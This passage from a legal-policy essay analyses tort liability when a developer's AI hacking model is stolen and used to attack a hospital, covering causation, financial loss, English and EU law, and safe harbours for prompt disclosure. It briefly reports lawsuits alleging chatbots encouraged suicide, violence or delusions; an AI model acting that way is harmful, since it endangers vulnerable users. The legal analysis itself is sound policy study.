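Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), expects courts to be flexible about such proof when a defendant was clearly at fault. He cites a case in which a ship's captain chose not to turn back for a crewman last seen more than five hours before anyone noticed he was missing. Nobody could show that a search would probably have saved the man, but the court awarded full damages. He also cites a federal ruling that if a careless act makes a kind of accident more likely, and that accident happens,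 a jury may infer that the act caused it. A judge angered by three months of concealment might well let the hospital's case reach a jury on this basis.

The developer would also argue that the criminals' decision to attack broke the link between its conduct and the harm. This argument sometimes works, as when the Indiana Courts (2011) ruled that a pilot's murder-suicide broke the link between an airport board's alleged negligence and his passenger's death. The argument should be weaker here. Under the older Restatement (Second), a crime doesn't excuse a defendant if the risk of that crime is what made the conduct careless, and the only reason to warn a hospital about a stolen hacking model is that criminals might use it.

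The two claims also cover different periods. Poor security could make the developer liable for every attack that the theft made possible, but silence could make it liable only for harm that a timely warning would have prevented. If the criminals had struck on 3 March, the hospital couldn't have done much in two days, so only the claim about security would remain.

### Losses that are only financial

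The patient's family has a better claim than the hospital. American negligence law readily compensates physical injury and property damage, but it requires people to avoid causing purely financial loss only in narrow circumstances. Without this limit, everyone who lost business because of an accident could sue.

Most of the hospital's $40 million would be lost income and the cost of rebuilding its systems. It could argue that the attackers damaged its property by scrambling its data, but courts disagree about whether data counts as property. A bank that lost money to fraud would find it even harder to recover its losses. If the family sued the hospital for leaving the ventilator exposed, the hospital could ask the developer to pay part of what it owed the family, which might be its most realistic way of recovering anything.

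Some writers would apply strict liability to advanced AI, as Alaska did to explosives. Tech Policy Press's *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* makes this case, but notes that the doctrine has traditionally covered physical harm, not financial loss or stolen data. So strict liability would mostly help the family.

### What legal scholars and legislators have proposed

Among scholars, Ramakrishnan deals most directly with stolen weights. In one of his examples, a developer doesn't adequately protect a model from its own staff, and an insider steals it and kills many people with it. Product liability, the law on defective goods, wouldn't apply because it covers only products that have been sold or distributed. Negligence law would apply, and he thinks courts often allow such claims when a thief takes something dangerous and the harm is severe and easy to foresee. His example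 concerns security, and he doesn't discuss a separate duty to warn strangers after a theft.

This gap matters because legislators have concentrated on product liability. A model state bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would classify frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers. The proposed federal AI LEAD Act also borrows from product liability. Neither approach applies naturally to a copy the developer never sold.

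The suits Ramakrishnan surveys mostly concern chatbots that allegedly encouraged suicide, violence or delusions, and none is about stolen weights. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let one suit go ahead against Character Technologies, which later settled it.

Scholars disagree more broadly about how much to expect from lawsuits. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, argues that liability makes developers bear the risks they impose on others. He was replying to van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, who wrote in Lawfare that tort law is one mechanism among several. Weil accepts that a developer can't pay for a catastrophe after it happens. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, he therefore proposes punitive damages, which exceed the victim's loss, in cases of smaller harm where the developer risked a much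 larger disaster.

Ramakrishnan has become more doubtful about relying on tort law. In the headline of a 2024 newspaper article, he called it the best way to regulate AI, and he thought then that detailed rules might be premature. By 2026 he had concluded that dangerous abilities were emerging and that governments needed to set requirements in advance.

### English and European law

An English court would start from a similar rule. In 1987 the House of Lords refused to hold the owners of an empty cinema liable when vandals started a fire there that spread to the neighbours. The judges recognised exceptions, including one for people who carelessly create a source of danger that others might predictably set off. The cinema's owners hadn't known about the vandals, so a developer that knew of a theft would be in a worse position. But English courts are reluctant to compensate purely financial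 losses, rarely award punitive damages, and usually make the loser pay much of the winner's legal bill, which would discourage a hospital from suing.

In 2025 the European Union dropped a proposed directive on AI liability that would have made it easier for victims to obtain evidence from AI companies and prove causation. A new product liability directive covers software that reaches the market after 9 December 2026, but only individuals can claim under it, so the patient's family might be able to use it but the hospital couldn't. The developer could also reply that it never put the thief's copy on the market. Most claims would therefore depend on national law. German courts have long required people who create a danger to take reasonable precautions, and French law is unusually willing to compensate financial loss.

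### Whether the threat of a lawsuit encourages silence

Liability for silence may not make developers speak up, because a developer that announces a theft also tells every later victim whom to sue for poor security. Ramakrishnan argues more generally that the prospect of lawsuits discourages companies from investigating and disclosing the harm they may have done. He finds this especially disturbing for AI because so much of what anyone knows about the risks comes from the developers.

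Suppose a stolen model will cause $500 million of harm that the law compensates. If the developer says nothing, there is a 10% chance that victims will trace the attacks to its model and win in court, so its expected liability is $50 million. If it warns people promptly, the harm falls to $400 million, but victims who know about the theft have a 60% chance of winning a claim that its security was poor, so its expected liability is $240 million. The warning prevents $100 million of harm but raises the developer's expected liability by $190 million.

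These figures are invented, but the problem is real for any developer with bad security and a good chance of escaping notice. A developer with excellent security has much less to fear, because its victims would struggle to prove it had been careless. So the law most discourages warnings from the companies that are most likely to need to give them.

In this example, a court would have to multiply the damages for concealment by nearly five before silence cost more than disclosure. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures consider extra damages when a developer injures someone and has neither discovered and disclosed the incident nor taken reasonable steps to do so. The reasonable-steps condition is valuable because a developer couldn't avoid the extra damages by not looking for incidents. But the victim would have to win an ordinary claim first. Telling the government alone would also count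 as disclosure, so a hospital that was never warned might receive nothing extra.

Even large penalties deter less if the company can't pay them. Suppose the developer is worth $5 billion and a stolen model will cause $200 billion of harm without a warning and $150 billion with one. Under strict liability, the developer is bankrupt in both cases and gains nothing by giving a warning. Under negligence, a prompt warning might persuade a jury that it had behaved reasonably. Ramakrishnan uses this kind of reasoning to argue for negligence over strict liability, and it seems particularly strong for warnings.

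### Protecting developers that report promptly

A safe harbour is a rule that shields a company from some liability if it meets conditions set by law. RAND's *Tort Liability and Governance for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a summary of a panel discussion, includes safe harbours among six suggested tools. ARI's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) describes giving developers immunity in return for outside audits and openness. It also discusses a fund that would pay victims quickly, regardless of who was at fault.

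Other fields have rules that protect people who report. American pilots who tell NASA about an unintentional breach of the rules within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, though not if they committed a crime or had an accident. CIRCIA will keep companies' reports out of court once its reporting duty begins. Neither rule stops an injured person from suing, and victims could still prove the facts in a CIRCIA report with other evidence.

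Giving developers full immunity for a prompt warning would go too far. A developer could then guard its weights badly, have them stolen, send a warning and owe nothing to the patient's family. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) counts stolen and misused models among the ways AI development could cause catastrophic damage, and criticizes developers' practices as often opaque. Immunity would remove one of the few reasons outsiders have to examine those practices.

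A narrower rule could get most of the benefit. A developer that warned a coordinator and the likely targets within, say, three days of finding a probable theft would face no punitive damages, and nobody could use the warning as an admission of carelessness. The law could also cap the developer's liability for poor security at half the victims' losses. A developer that knowingly hid a theft would pay three times the losses. In the example above, the amount the developer could expect to pay falls to $120 million if it warns and rises to $150 million if it stays silent, so it would do better to warn.

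Under the cap, the patient's family would get only half of what it lost. A fund like the one ARI describes could pay the rest, perhaps financed by a levy on all large developers. The three-day period should also pause if the police ask in writing for a delay, because otherwise a developer that agreed to wait could lose its protection.
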